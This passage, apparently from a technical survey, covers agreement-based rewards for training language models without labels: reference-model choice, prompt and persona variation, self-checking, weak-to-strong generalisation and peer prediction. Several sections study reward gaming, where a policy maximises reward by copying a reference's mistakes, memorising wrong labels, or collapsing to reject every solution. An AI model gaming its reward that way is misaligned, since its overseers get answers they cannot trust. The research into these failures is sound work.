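| Qwen2.5-3B | MiniCPM3-4B | 41 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3.5-mini | 29 | 31.2 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 31.2 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
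| Qwen2.5-7B | Itself, resampled | 65 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 51 | 24.2 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 52 | 24.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

A reference model from a different family isn't necessarily useful. Qwen2.5-3B's matches with Phi-3.5-mini would be wrong twice as often as its matches with Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than matches between two samples from Qwen itself. Counting only the problems that exactly one of Qwen and the reference model solves would miss this difference, because Phi and Llama look equally useful by that measure. Phi shares no more wrong answers with Qwen than MiniCPM3 does, but it is right so rarely that wrong answers make up a larger share of its matches.

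The Llama models were the best partners for both policies, but the counts are small. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same wrong answer as Llama on 12 problems and repeated its own wrong answer on 22, a difference that could partly be chance. The difference was more convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, with counts of 9 and 26. In training, a partner's target is the majority of 12 answers, so the rates of wrong rewards would differ from those in the table.

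### Specialists and larger references

Models from one family can complement each other if their later training differs. Yuan and colleagues found this when they trained mathematics and coding specialists together. The coding questions came from LiveCodeBench-Execution, which asks what a program will output, so the models could vote on short answers as they do in mathematics. The test suits specialists unusually well because every question fell in one partner's field. A comparison with two general models would show how much the specialisation added.

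Size matters when the reference scores free text. Gorbett and Shirazi trained one policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with eight different references, including the random network. The smallest real model was Gemma-3-270M, which comes from another family. Judges preferred the policy trained with it to the untrained policy only about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the reference was a copy of the policy. Within the Qwen family, using the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct brought no further gain. The best results came from references in other families, but the largest of those had about 4 billion parameters and the largest Qwen reference had 1.5 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from that of size.

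### Weighting the votes

A developer with several reference models can give some of their votes more weight. Yuan and colleagues' pooled vote slightly outperformed TTRL, and most of that gain came from weighting votes by self-consistency. Liu instead weighted each panel member by its measured accuracy, which didn't help. Six of the seven benchmark scores changed by 0.2 points or less, and GPQA fell from 35.9 to 34.8 per cent, or two fewer correct answers.

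These results are compatible because the two kinds of weight work differently. Liu's panel had three members with one vote each. If two agree, they outweigh the third unless it is more accurate than both combined. Apart from that case, accuracy weights can change the winner only when no two members agree, so this test had little chance of showing a benefit.

Self-consistency weights can favour a different model on each problem, and they need no labels. Liu's finding that agreement among one model's answers is a good sign of reliability supports using them.

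The weights can stop distinguishing between models during training, though. Once each model gives the same answer in all 16 samples, every model has a weight of 1, whether or not it is right. The measured gains from weighting are also small and come from single runs, so equal votes are a reasonable default.

### A procedure for choosing reference models

No experiment has tested a full procedure for choosing references, but the evidence supports this one:

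1. **Collect a few hundred labelled problems from the field where the policy will train.** With 500 problems, Liu could predict a panel's accuracy to within about 1.4 points, and with 198 to within about 5. Measurements from another field are a poor substitute, since the error correlation of one mixed panel ranged from 0.41 to 0.56 across five benchmarks.
2. **Have the policy and each candidate answer every problem.** Record each candidate's accuracy, how often exactly one of the pair is right, and how often both give the same wrong answer. Then work out what share of their matching answers is wrong.
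3. **Prefer a candidate that is about as accurate as the policy and produces few wrong matches.** Other families are a good place to look first. A somewhat weaker candidate can still be the best choice, as Llama-3.1-8B was for Qwen2.5-7B. Differences of two or three points between candidates mean little with 500 problems.
4. **Check during training how often the models' majority answers match.** This needs no labels, but agreement also rises when both models learn the right answers, so the developer should retest both on the labelled problems. If agreement climbs while accuracy stalls or falls, the models are probably reinforcing shared mistakes, and the developer should stop or change the reference.

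## Changing the prompt or persona instead of the model

A developer can also get several voters from one model by giving it different prompts. This avoids storing and running the weights of a second model family. The model can answer the same problem under any number of prompts, and each answer takes about as much compute as another ordinary sample.

Changing the prompt may be a poor substitute for changing the model, because every prompt uses the same weights. A new prompt produces another guess if the model never learned a fact, and it will often bring out the same misconception if the model learned one. New prompts can help only with mistakes that depend on how the model approaches a problem, such as overlooking a condition in a wordy question.

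An extension of the formula for effective voters expresses this doubt in numbers. Suppose the developer writes M prompts and draws N samples with each. Let ρ_same be the error correlation between two samples from the same prompt, and ρ_diff the correlation between samples from different prompts. Together the samples are worth

n_eff = 1 / [ρ_diff + (ρ_same − ρ_diff)/M + (1 − ρ_same)/(MN)]

independent voters. Extra samples and extra prompts shrink the last two terms, but nothing shrinks ρ_diff, which reflects the errors that survive a change of prompt. In Liu's tests, repeated samples from one model had an average error correlation of 0.68. If a change of prompt lowered that to 0.60, 100 samples from one prompt would be worth 1.5 voters and 20 samples from each of five prompts 1.6, and no number of prompts could take the total past 1.7. Liu's models from different families, with a correlation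 of 0.47, have a limit of 2.1.

The value of a new prompt therefore depends on how much it lowers the correlation. Researchers have varied the wording of the question, the instructions on method and the model's persona, and the evidence differs for each.

### Rewording the question

In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) had a language model turn each task into questions. Given the claim "John went to the park", the model might write "Did John go to the park?" and "Where did John go?", then answer both from the accompanying text. Each answer counts as a vote on whether the claim is true.

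They measured how much the errors of different prompts overlap, using GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They defined overlap as the number of questions that both prompts get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. It averaged 42.2 per cent when the prompts differed only in their worked examples and 39.9 per cent when they used different templates. For comparison, they give 25 per cent, the overlap for two independent prompts that are each right 60 per cent of the time. That comparison probably exaggerates the dependence. Independent prompts with error rate e overlap by e/(2 − e), and on two of the tasks the original prompts were right only about 37 and 57 per cent of the time, so independent errors would overlap by 46 and 28 per cent.

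A majority vote counts two near-duplicate prompts as two separate votes. Arora and colleagues replace it with *weak supervision*, which estimates from the votes alone how accurate each prompt is and which prompts depend on each other. If three yes-or-no prompts make independent errors, their accuracies can be calculated from how often each pair agrees. The edge of a prompt with accuracy p is defined as 2p − 1, and two prompts with edges e₁ and e₂ agree on a share (1 + e₁e₂)/2 of questions. If prompts 1 and 2 agree on 62 per cent of questions, 1 and 3 on 56, and 2 and 3 on 54, the products of their edges are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The edge of prompt 1 is then √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, which gives an accuracy of 80 per cent without any labelled questions. The full method also finds pairs of prompts that agree more than their accuracies explain and gives them less weight.

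This method beat a majority vote by up to 8.7 points but did worse on 4 of 20 tasks, by at most one point. On the nine tasks where it found dependence between prompts, accounting for that dependence added 2.2 points on average. Like any agreement signal, it misses mistakes that all the prompts share.

The results are also relevant to the doubt about stored knowledge. Combining prompts raised accuracy from 61.7 to 75.1 per cent on RTE, where a short passage contains everything the model needs. It left accuracy almost unchanged on two sets of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory (19.7 to 19.6 per cent and 44.2 to 44.1). These results aren't directly comparable, because the factual questions used a plain majority vote. Much of the overall benefit also came from finding better question formats. T0, a model family already fine-tuned on many prompts, gained only 2.9 points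 over ordinary prompting, compared with 11 to 12 for three other families.

Co-RL+ also uses rewording in training, giving one model of each pair rephrased questions. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite every MATH problem for this, usually by setting it in a concrete scenario, which roughly doubled its length. A question about the vertical asymptotes of y = 2/(x² + x − 6) became one about the temperature of a chemical reaction. All 300 rewrites in a sample kept the original answer.

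With rewritten questions, the two models' majority answers matched on 60.4 per cent of problems at the end of training, compared with 68.4 per cent for mixed-family pairs without rewriting. That drop is about 70 per cent as large as the drop from pairing a model with one from another family instead of a copy of itself. Average accuracy rose slightly. With its Llama partner, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3 per cent when questions were rewritten and 58.2 per cent in what appears to be the run without rewriting.

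The lower agreement may mean only that longer, wordier questions made one model wrong more often, and Yang and colleagues don't report in how many of the new disagreements one model was right. They also reworded questions only for pairs of models from different families, so the experiment can't show what rewording would do for two copies of one model. The method also relied on outside help, since a much larger model did the rewording. *Co-rewarding* comes closer to testing the effect of wording alone. A single policy answers each question in its original and paraphrased forms, and the majority answer to each form becomes the target for the other. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 81.2 per cent on MATH-500 this way, against 79.8 with an ordinary majority reward.

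### Changing the instructions on method

A prompt can include solved examples to show a model how to work. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) varied these examples while keeping 100 samples per question. If all the samples use the same set of examples, any recurring mistake that set encourages affects all 100 solutions, but with five sets it affects only the 20 solutions that use that set. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a plain majority vote on GSM8K for OpenAI's code-davinci-002.

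| Sets of worked examples | Samples per set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 79.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 73.0 |

Two older OpenAI models gained 2.4 and 3.1 points from using five sets of examples. They also gave more different final answers per question, so the examples changed the answers as well as the style of the reasoning. Results elsewhere were less consistent. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, code-davinci-002 appears to gain 1.5 points in one table, but another table lists the same vote at 75.4 per cent, which would be a loss of 1.9 points.

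The seven-point drop in the last row is puzzling. By the formula above, 100 prompts used once each should do at least as well as five prompts used 20 times, if the prompts are equally good on average. Li and colleagues conclude that combining varied prompts with repeated sampling works best, but they don't explain the drop. The paper's best-known figure for GSM8K, 83.2 per cent, also depends on a separate verifier they trained on problems with known answers.

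A bigger change of method is to ask the model to check a solution instead of writing one. Pan and colleagues built CoVerRL, their answer to the consensus trap, around this change. One set of weights alternates between the two jobs:

1. The policy writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the draft target.
2. The same policy, with a prompt that asks for a check, judges up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If half or more of the verdicts are negative, the problem drops out of that training step.
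3. The policy also judges a solution with the least common answer. It earns a reward for calling the majority answer correct and the rare answer incorrect.
4. Wherever a verdict is negative, the policy writes six revised solutions, which earn a reward for matching the target.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA. In the last column, the policy checked its own answer and tried again if it found a fault.

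| Policy | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

Pan and colleagues highlight gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points, which include the second attempt. The first answer improved by 2.7 to 3.8 points. That is more than Yuan and colleagues gained from pooling four different models, though the two experiments used different training data and tests.

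To test whether this gain comes from the new instruction or from the training, Pan and colleagues ran a version in which the policy checked solutions but never trained on checking. Qwen3-1.7B-Base then averaged 33.4 per cent on its first answers, almost the same as TTRL's 33.1, so asking the model to check its own work without training it to do so added almost nothing.

The checking scores suggest why. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B judged its MATH-500 solutions correctly 54.0 per cent of the time, but 50.1 per cent of the solutions were right, so approving all of them would have scored 50.1. After training, its verdicts were right 86.5 per cent of the time and its solutions 76.8 per cent, so its checking was about ten points better than approving everything, up from about four. Most of the rise from 54.0 to 86.5 that Pan and colleagues report therefore comes from the solutions getting better.

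Even after training, the checker missed many wrong solutions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share it rejected rose from about 22 to nearly 50 per cent, while it wrongly rejected about 5 per cent of correct ones. Its training labels also come from the majority vote, so when the majority is wrong, the policy earns a reward for approving a wrong answer. The method works because most majorities are right, which lets the policy learn signs of bad reasoning that carry over between problems. A misconception that produces the majority answer on every problem of some kind would pass the check.

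Checking can also collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an earlier solve-and-check method, the Llama policy learned to reject every solution, and its accuracy after checking fell from about 45 per cent to almost zero. CoVerRL avoids this by training on equal numbers of approvals and rejections. The checker also has to reason at length. Without an extended reasoning mode, its responses shrank within 100 training steps to bare verdicts such as "The answer is correct" and were less accurate.

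### Giving the model a persona

A persona tells the model who it is, such as a meticulous analyst or a sceptic. Most tests of personas use *multi-agent debate*, in which copies of a model revise their answers after reading each other's, as in *MAPoRL*. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) notes that researchers usually assign personas by hand and rarely test them as a separate variable.

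Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested personas on 23 open models from eleven developers. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, with or without personas. The control was a majority vote over nine independent samples, the same number of answers as a debate generates. For each model, Ferreira and colleagues took a list of 50 deliberately odd personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and picked the three whose internal representations in that model differed most. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 100 questions per task.

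| Task | One answer | Debate | Debate with personas | Vote of nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 80.6 |

Personas made debate less accurate on every task, and on CommonsenseQA they removed most of its benefit. Debate without personas did no better than a vote of nine samples and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

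The loss could come from variety among the personas or from the personas themselves. Ferreira and colleagues built eleven trios for each model, ranging from the three most similar personas to the three most different. The most similar trio did worst, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on GSM8K and 7.3 below on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was then flat or rose slightly as the personas became more different. The loss therefore came from having a persona at all, not from variety.

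The most important result for an agreement reward is that more varied personas didn't make the copies disagree more often in the first round, before they had read each other's answers. Across 92 combinations of model and task, the average rank correlation between persona variety and disagreement was −0.01. The personas must have changed some answers, since accuracy fell, but making them more distinct didn't spread the errors over different problems. These were extreme personas on mostly small models, and milder professional ones might reduce accuracy less.

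Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested more ordinary roles on a stronger model. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and judged whether a given text supported a claim. Here the personas did change which questions the panel got wrong, but they did so by shifting its threshold for calling a claim supported, which trades one kind of error for another. The panel leaned towards "not supported" when the sceptic spoke first and towards "supported" when the advocate did.

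Ji then used an automated search to rewrite the persona prompts. The best rewrite raised accuracy on held-out questions by 5.8 points, and by 5.0 in a repeat, although the first result isn't significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tried. But 49 of the 120 questions stayed wrong under every set of prompts, so even choosing the best set for each question would have given only 59 per cent accuracy. Some of these failures may come from the fixed rule that combined the verdicts, or from faulty labels, rather than from the model's weights.

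None of the main training studies on agreement rewards uses agreement between personas as the reward. The closest is Xue and colleagues' CoMAS, which has a solver, a critic and a scorer. Based on Ferreira and colleagues' evidence, rewarding agreement between personas would probably give the policy less accurate targets than its own plain samples do.

### Prompted copies against different models

Ji reports error correlations of 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86 for the three pairs of personas, with the highest between the advocate and the domain expert. The average is 0.68, the same as Liu found for repeated samples from one model with the same prompt. By the formula for effective voters, the three personas are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The tasks and models differ, so the match is partly luck, but there is no evidence here that personas made the copies more independent than resampling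 does.

Ferreira and colleagues also formed 80 teams of three different models. When the teams debated, these mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies of one model. This is the clearest sign in these studies that different models correct each other in a way that copies can't, though some of the difference may come from a strong model persuading weaker ones.

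Mixed teams did not need to debate to be useful. A vote over nine independent answers from the same three models averaged 89.4 per cent, one point more than the debate, while a vote over nine samples from a single model averaged 84.8 per cent. The gap between the two votes overstates the value of mixing, because the teams came from only 19 of the 23 models and a vote can benefit from a team's strongest member. Ferreira and colleagues find that a team's accuracy followed the strength of its members, not their variety.

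They didn't directly compare personas with different models of matched strength as sources of variety. A developer with room for only one model can run a small version of this comparison by treating each prompt as a candidate in the procedure for choosing reference models. If the policy gives the same wrong answer under two different prompts about as often as it does when sampled twice from one prompt, the new prompt has changed only the style of the answers.

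## When the reference models are weaker than the model being trained

A developer training one of the strongest available models has only weaker outside models to use as references. The model being trained is also the most likely to outgrow the available answer keys, so it matters whether a weaker reference can improve a stronger model or only makes it worse.

### The cap

Suppose the reference is right on 60 per cent of problems. A policy that answers every problem correctly agrees with the reference only on those problems, so it gets an average reward of 0.6, while a policy that copies the reference, mistakes included, gets 1.0. Training that fully maximized this reward would turn the perfect policy into the copy, and accuracy would fall from 100 to 60 per cent.

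GRPO would not change a perfect policy, because all its rollouts on a problem get the same reward, but it can make a nearly perfect one worse. If the policy gives the reference's wrong answer once in 20 attempts, a group of 12 rollouts contains at least one such answer 46 per cent of the time. If only one rollout matches the reference, its advantage is √11, or about 3.3, so the update strongly reinforces the mistake.

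In the equations from Yang and colleagues, the same limit applies to each problem. With a frozen reference, the policy's chance of answering correctly rises towards 1 if the reference is right more than half the time and falls towards 0 if it is right less often.

In the long run, the policy is therefore right on exactly the problems that the reference gets right more than half the time. The share of such problems can be higher than the reference's accuracy on single answers. For example, a reference that is right 60 per cent of the time on 70 per cent of problems, and 10 per cent of the time on the rest, has an accuracy of 45 per cent but caps the policy's accuracy at 70 per cent. A policy that starts at 55 per cent can improve with this reference, but one that starts at 80 per cent will get worse.

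The policy can take a long time to lose accuracy. Under the equations, with 12 rollouts per problem, a policy that is right 99 per cent of the time changes about 375 times more slowly than one that is right half the time. A short training run could therefore improve the answers the policy is unsure of before it damages the ones it knows.

### Two unequal models that train each other

Joint training changes the outcome because the reference also learns. If a policy is right 60 per cent of the time on a problem and its partner is right 30 per cent of the time, the policy would end up right if trained alone. By the theorem for two models that train each other, however, both end up wrong, because their chances of being right add up to less than 100 per cent.

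With three rollouts per model, the partner's majority answer is right 21.6 per cent of the time and the policy's 64.8 per cent. The policy's chance of answering correctly initially falls 2.5 times as fast as the partner's rises. By the time the policy's chance has dropped to 0.5, the partner's has reached only about 0.32, and both fall from then on. The partner would have had to start above 0.4 for both models to end up right.

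A policy that starts out confident in the correct answer is safer. If it gives that answer probability 0.9 and its partner gives it 0.3, the sum is 1.2 and both reach the correct answer. A frozen reference at 0.3 would eventually pull the same policy to the wrong answer. In theory, then, it is better to train a weak reference alongside a strong policy than to freeze the reference.

Because the equations merge all wrong answers into one, these results overstate the danger of a weak reference on problems where wrong answers scatter.

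### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The cap assumes that training can change the policy's answer to one problem without affecting the others. Experiments at OpenAI showed how much this matters. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak models to supervise strong ones as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. For each task, they did the following:

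1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those imperfect labels, which gives the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives the *strong ceiling*.

Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

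If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores no higher than the supervisor, so its PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues expect this result with unlimited training data.

They used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, by very different amounts:

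| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

A policy can become more accurate than its reference because a model with shared parameters learns rules more easily than exceptions. Suppose the reference is wrong on 40 per cent of problems, and half of its mistakes follow a pattern, such as always dropping the negative root of an equation, while the rest follow none. A policy that can't memorise individual problems will learn to drop negative roots but won't learn the irregular mistakes. It ends up right on 80 per cent of problems, 20 points above the reference. It also earns a reward of 0.8, while a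 perfect policy would earn only 0.6, so the reward still favours copying the patterned mistakes.

The students did copy some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

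Later theory supports this explanation. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound for the case where the strong model can't fit the weak model's mistakes without making other errors. The bound covers corrected labels and examples that the weak model is too unsure to label. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the strong student's gain grows with its disagreement with the weak teacher, which fits the finding that larger students copied fewer errors.

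Training on a weaker model's labels can fail, even in theory. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) studies a simplified classifier whose teacher's labels are close to random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalises successfully or ends up guessing too. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and use its broader pretraining for the hard ones. The teacher therefore can't supply an ability that the student's pretraining lacks.

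An agreement reward differs from these experiments in ways that could help or hurt. The supervisors in the OpenAI study had been trained on correct labels for the task, while an agreement reward's references usually have not. The study's language tasks had two possible answers, so any two models that were both wrong agreed, which happens less often on open mathematics problems. Results can also look better when the test data resembles the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines whether reward models trained on weak labels keep their advantage when the preferences they must predict change.

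### Wrong labels and weak teachers in reinforcement learning

Rahman and colleagues tested how many wrong labels reinforcement learning can tolerate by corrupting the answers to between 0 and 90 per cent of the training problems. Qwen models still generalised on mathematics and science, subjects well covered in their pretraining. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles got worse once at least half the answers were wrong. Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level of corruption, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers.

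Weaker reference models can cap the trained model's performance if it memorises their answers, because a policy that can store an answer for each problem doesn't need to learn a general rule. Rahman and colleagues found that the best predictor of which models generalise is whether their reasoning steps support their final answers before reinforcement learning begins. Variety in the answers alone didn't predict generalisation. But a weaker model's mistakes may be more regular than deliberately corrupted labels, and so easier to learn.

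Direct imitation can make a stronger model worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter student to match a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's next-word probabilities on solutions the student wrote itself. The student scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024 before training and about 50 per cent after, close to the teacher's 51.3.

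They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. For a response y to a problem x, the signal is

Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x),

where π_before and π_after are the probabilities the small model gives to the response before and after its own reinforcement learning. If training doubled the probability of a response, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. If the small model liked a response just as much before training, Δ is 0, however likely the response is. The student learns to favour responses with a high Δ while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

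With this signal, the 7B student rose from 56.7 to 63.1 per cent. Qwen3-4B, which started 21 points above the trained teacher, rose from 72.5 to 77.6. The 7B student's gain is only about two of the 30 problems, but both students also improved on AIME 2025, by 8.3 and 3.2 points respectively. The small teacher was trained with an answer key, so the method still needs labels. An agreement reward could replace the key in the small model's training, but Feng and colleagues didn't test that.

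*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher even less influence. It argues that a student trained to match any target built from the weak teacher stays tied to that teacher. Its method uses the change in the weak model only to rescale updates from the student's own rewards. Rewarding agreement with a weak, frozen reference is the kind of direct matching that both papers try to avoid, although it matches only final answers, so the policy can still reason in its own way.

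### Unequal partners in Co-RL

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with weaker reference models. They used Qwen2.5-3B either as a teacher, which supplied the reward without learning from the 7B model, or as a partner in joint training. They also trained the 7B model jointly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has more parameters but scores lower. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks and how much of the gain from a ground-truth reward each method achieved.

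| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Share of the ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.4% | 0% |
| Own majority (TTRL) | 54.9% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as one-way teacher | 55.8% | 72% |
| Joint training with Qwen2.5-3B | 57.4% | 93% |
| Joint training with Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 104% |
| Ground-truth reward | 57.9% | 100% |

The PGR would be misleading here because the untrained 7B model already scores above its teacher. With the 3B model's 42.1 per cent as the baseline, the untrained 7B model would have a PGR of 0.53.

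No weak reference made the 7B model worse than it was at the start, so the cap didn't take effect in these runs. Joint training beat the one-way teacher by 1.6 points, which also fits the theory. The 3B partner improved from 42.1 to 47.8 per cent during joint training, so it could supply better targets as training went on.

There is less evidence that a weak reference beats no reference. The policy scored only 0.9 points higher with the one-way teacher than with TTRL, in what appear to be single runs, and TTRL was the weakest of the four single-model methods on this policy. With RENT, one of the confidence rewards, the policy reached 56.7 per cent without any partner, which is more than it reached with the one-way teacher and only 0.7 points less than with the 3B partner.

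The gap between the models was also modest. On the 500 problems Yang and colleagues used to compare errors, the 7B model was right and the 3B model wrong about 19 per cent of the time, and the reverse was true about 5 per cent of the time. The 3B model could therefore correct few of the 7B model's mistakes, but it also had limited opportunity to mislead it.

The widest gap in their experiments was about 20 points, between two models that read images, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training with the weaker partner left the stronger model within half a point of its TTRL score on both training sets. When Yuan and colleagues pooled the votes of four models, the two that were strongest after TTRL also gained almost nothing from the others.

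Three conditions that would test the cap more severely are missing:

- **Larger gaps.** Gaps of 8 to 20 points are small compared with those in the OpenAI study. No language-only pair in joint training tested a reference that was wrong on nearly every problem the policy found difficult.
- **Longer training.** With 128 problems per batch, two passes through even the full MATH training set of 7,500 problems would give fewer than 120 updates, too few to show where a long run ends.
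- **Problems that only the stronger model can solve.** Yang and colleagues report averages over whole benchmarks. These could rise while accuracy fell on the problems where the policy was right and the reference wrong, which is where the theory predicts the damage.

### Remedies

A developer can keep the agreement reward and limit the influence of weak references, for example by weighting each model's votes by its self-consistency. Suppose a strong policy gives the right answer in 12 of 16 samples, and three weaker models each give the same wrong answer in 6 of 16. An unweighted pooled vote chooses the wrong answer, by 18 votes to 12. If each vote is weighted by the fraction of that model's samples that gave the same answer, the right answer wins by 9 to 6.75. The next section covers rules that change the reward itself, including training with a much smaller scorer.

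Weighting the votes works only if the weaker models' answers are less consistent. If each weaker model gave the same wrong answer in 10 of its 16 samples, that answer would win the weighted vote by 18.75 to 9. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, InternLM3-8B, the strongest model before training, gained the least from weighting, 0.26 points. Weighting also can't guarantee that a group beats its best member, and an unweighted vote of 15 models on Colombian law did not.

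The developer can also abstain when the vote is split. Suppose a reference answers a problem 12 times, and the developer trains on the problem only if at least nine answers match. If the reference is right 30 per cent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the wrong answer passes in 49 per cent of cases and the right one in 0.2 per cent. If its wrong answers are scattered, almost nothing passes. Abstaining therefore removes the scattered errors, which were mostly harmless, and keeps many of the repeated ones.

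A panel of references catches more of these mistakes, but not the ones that all its members share. Shared mistakes affected 14.3 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions for Liu's panel. Most of the problems that pass are also easy for a strong policy.

A developer could instead take the target from the policy's own majority and use the reference only as a filter, skipping any problem where the two majorities differ. In Yang and colleagues' model with a frozen reference and three rollouts per model, the expected push on the policy is then proportional to

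p(1 − p) × [p + V(r) − 1].

Here p is the policy's chance of answering correctly, r is the reference's, and V(r) is the chance that the reference's majority answer is right. Unlike a plain agreement reward, this lets the policy's own accuracy affect whether it moves towards the correct answer. If the reference is right 30 per cent of the time, V(r) is 0.216, so the policy moves towards the correct answer when p is above 0.784. A policy with p = 0.9 would therefore move towards the correct answer, whereas training it to match a frozen reference would eventually pull it to the wrong one.

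The filter doesn't solve the problem for the policy with accuracy 0.6. Both majorities are right 14 per cent of the time and both are wrong 28 per cent of the time, so most of the problems that pass have wrong targets. The calculation overstates the danger when wrong answers vary, because two wrong majorities then often differ. In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues required a formal proof, which is a much better filter than a weak model.

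Burns and colleagues also tried adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student on language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. The term slightly reduced the performance of smaller students. The nearest equivalent for an agreement reward is a pooled vote that includes the policy's own samples, but if those samples make up a large enough share of the vote, the risk of collapse returns.

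Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data when the student was much stronger than the model labeling its data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to correct labels recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap between the two models than training to the end. Stopping according to the weak labels gave only about a third of that benefit, because the weak labels can't show when the student starts copying their mistakes. A developer who trains a strong policy on weak references therefore needs some problems with known answers, including ones that the references get wrong.

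## Reward rules that discourage popular but untrue answers

An agreement reward favours the answer that a policy's references will probably give, even when the policy has strong evidence for another answer. Suppose a policy assigns a 70 per cent probability to X being the correct answer to a problem, and its reference answers Y 80 per cent of the time and X otherwise. If a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0, answering X earns 0.2 on average and answering Y earns 0.8. Answering Y would earn more even if the policy assigned X a probability of 100 per cent.

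The policy doesn't have to work this out, because GRPO reinforces whichever answers match the target. Here the target is usually Y, whereas with a self-consistency reward it would usually be X.

Collapsed models that all give the same answer to everything also earn the full reward, and if only one of them switched to the correct answer, it would earn nothing. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone. They have studied the problem in people whose judgements nobody can check, such as reviewers and online workers.

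### Treating an answer as a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a remedy called *peer prediction*. It converts each person's report into a forecast of what another person will report, then pays the first person according to the forecast's accuracy.

In their example, half of all products are good. Buyers have a good experience with 85 per cent of good products and 45 per cent of bad ones. After one buyer has a bad experience, the probability that the next buyer has a good one is still 0.54, because good experiences are common. If the first buyer gets one point for matching the next buyer's honest report, the expected reward is therefore 0.54 points for a false report and 0.46 for an honest one.

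Peer prediction scores the same buyer as follows:

1. The buyer reports "good" or "bad".
2. The operator works out the probability of each report from the next buyer. After "bad", the forecast is 54 per cent "good". After "good", it is 71 per cent.
3. The next buyer reports, and the first buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that report.

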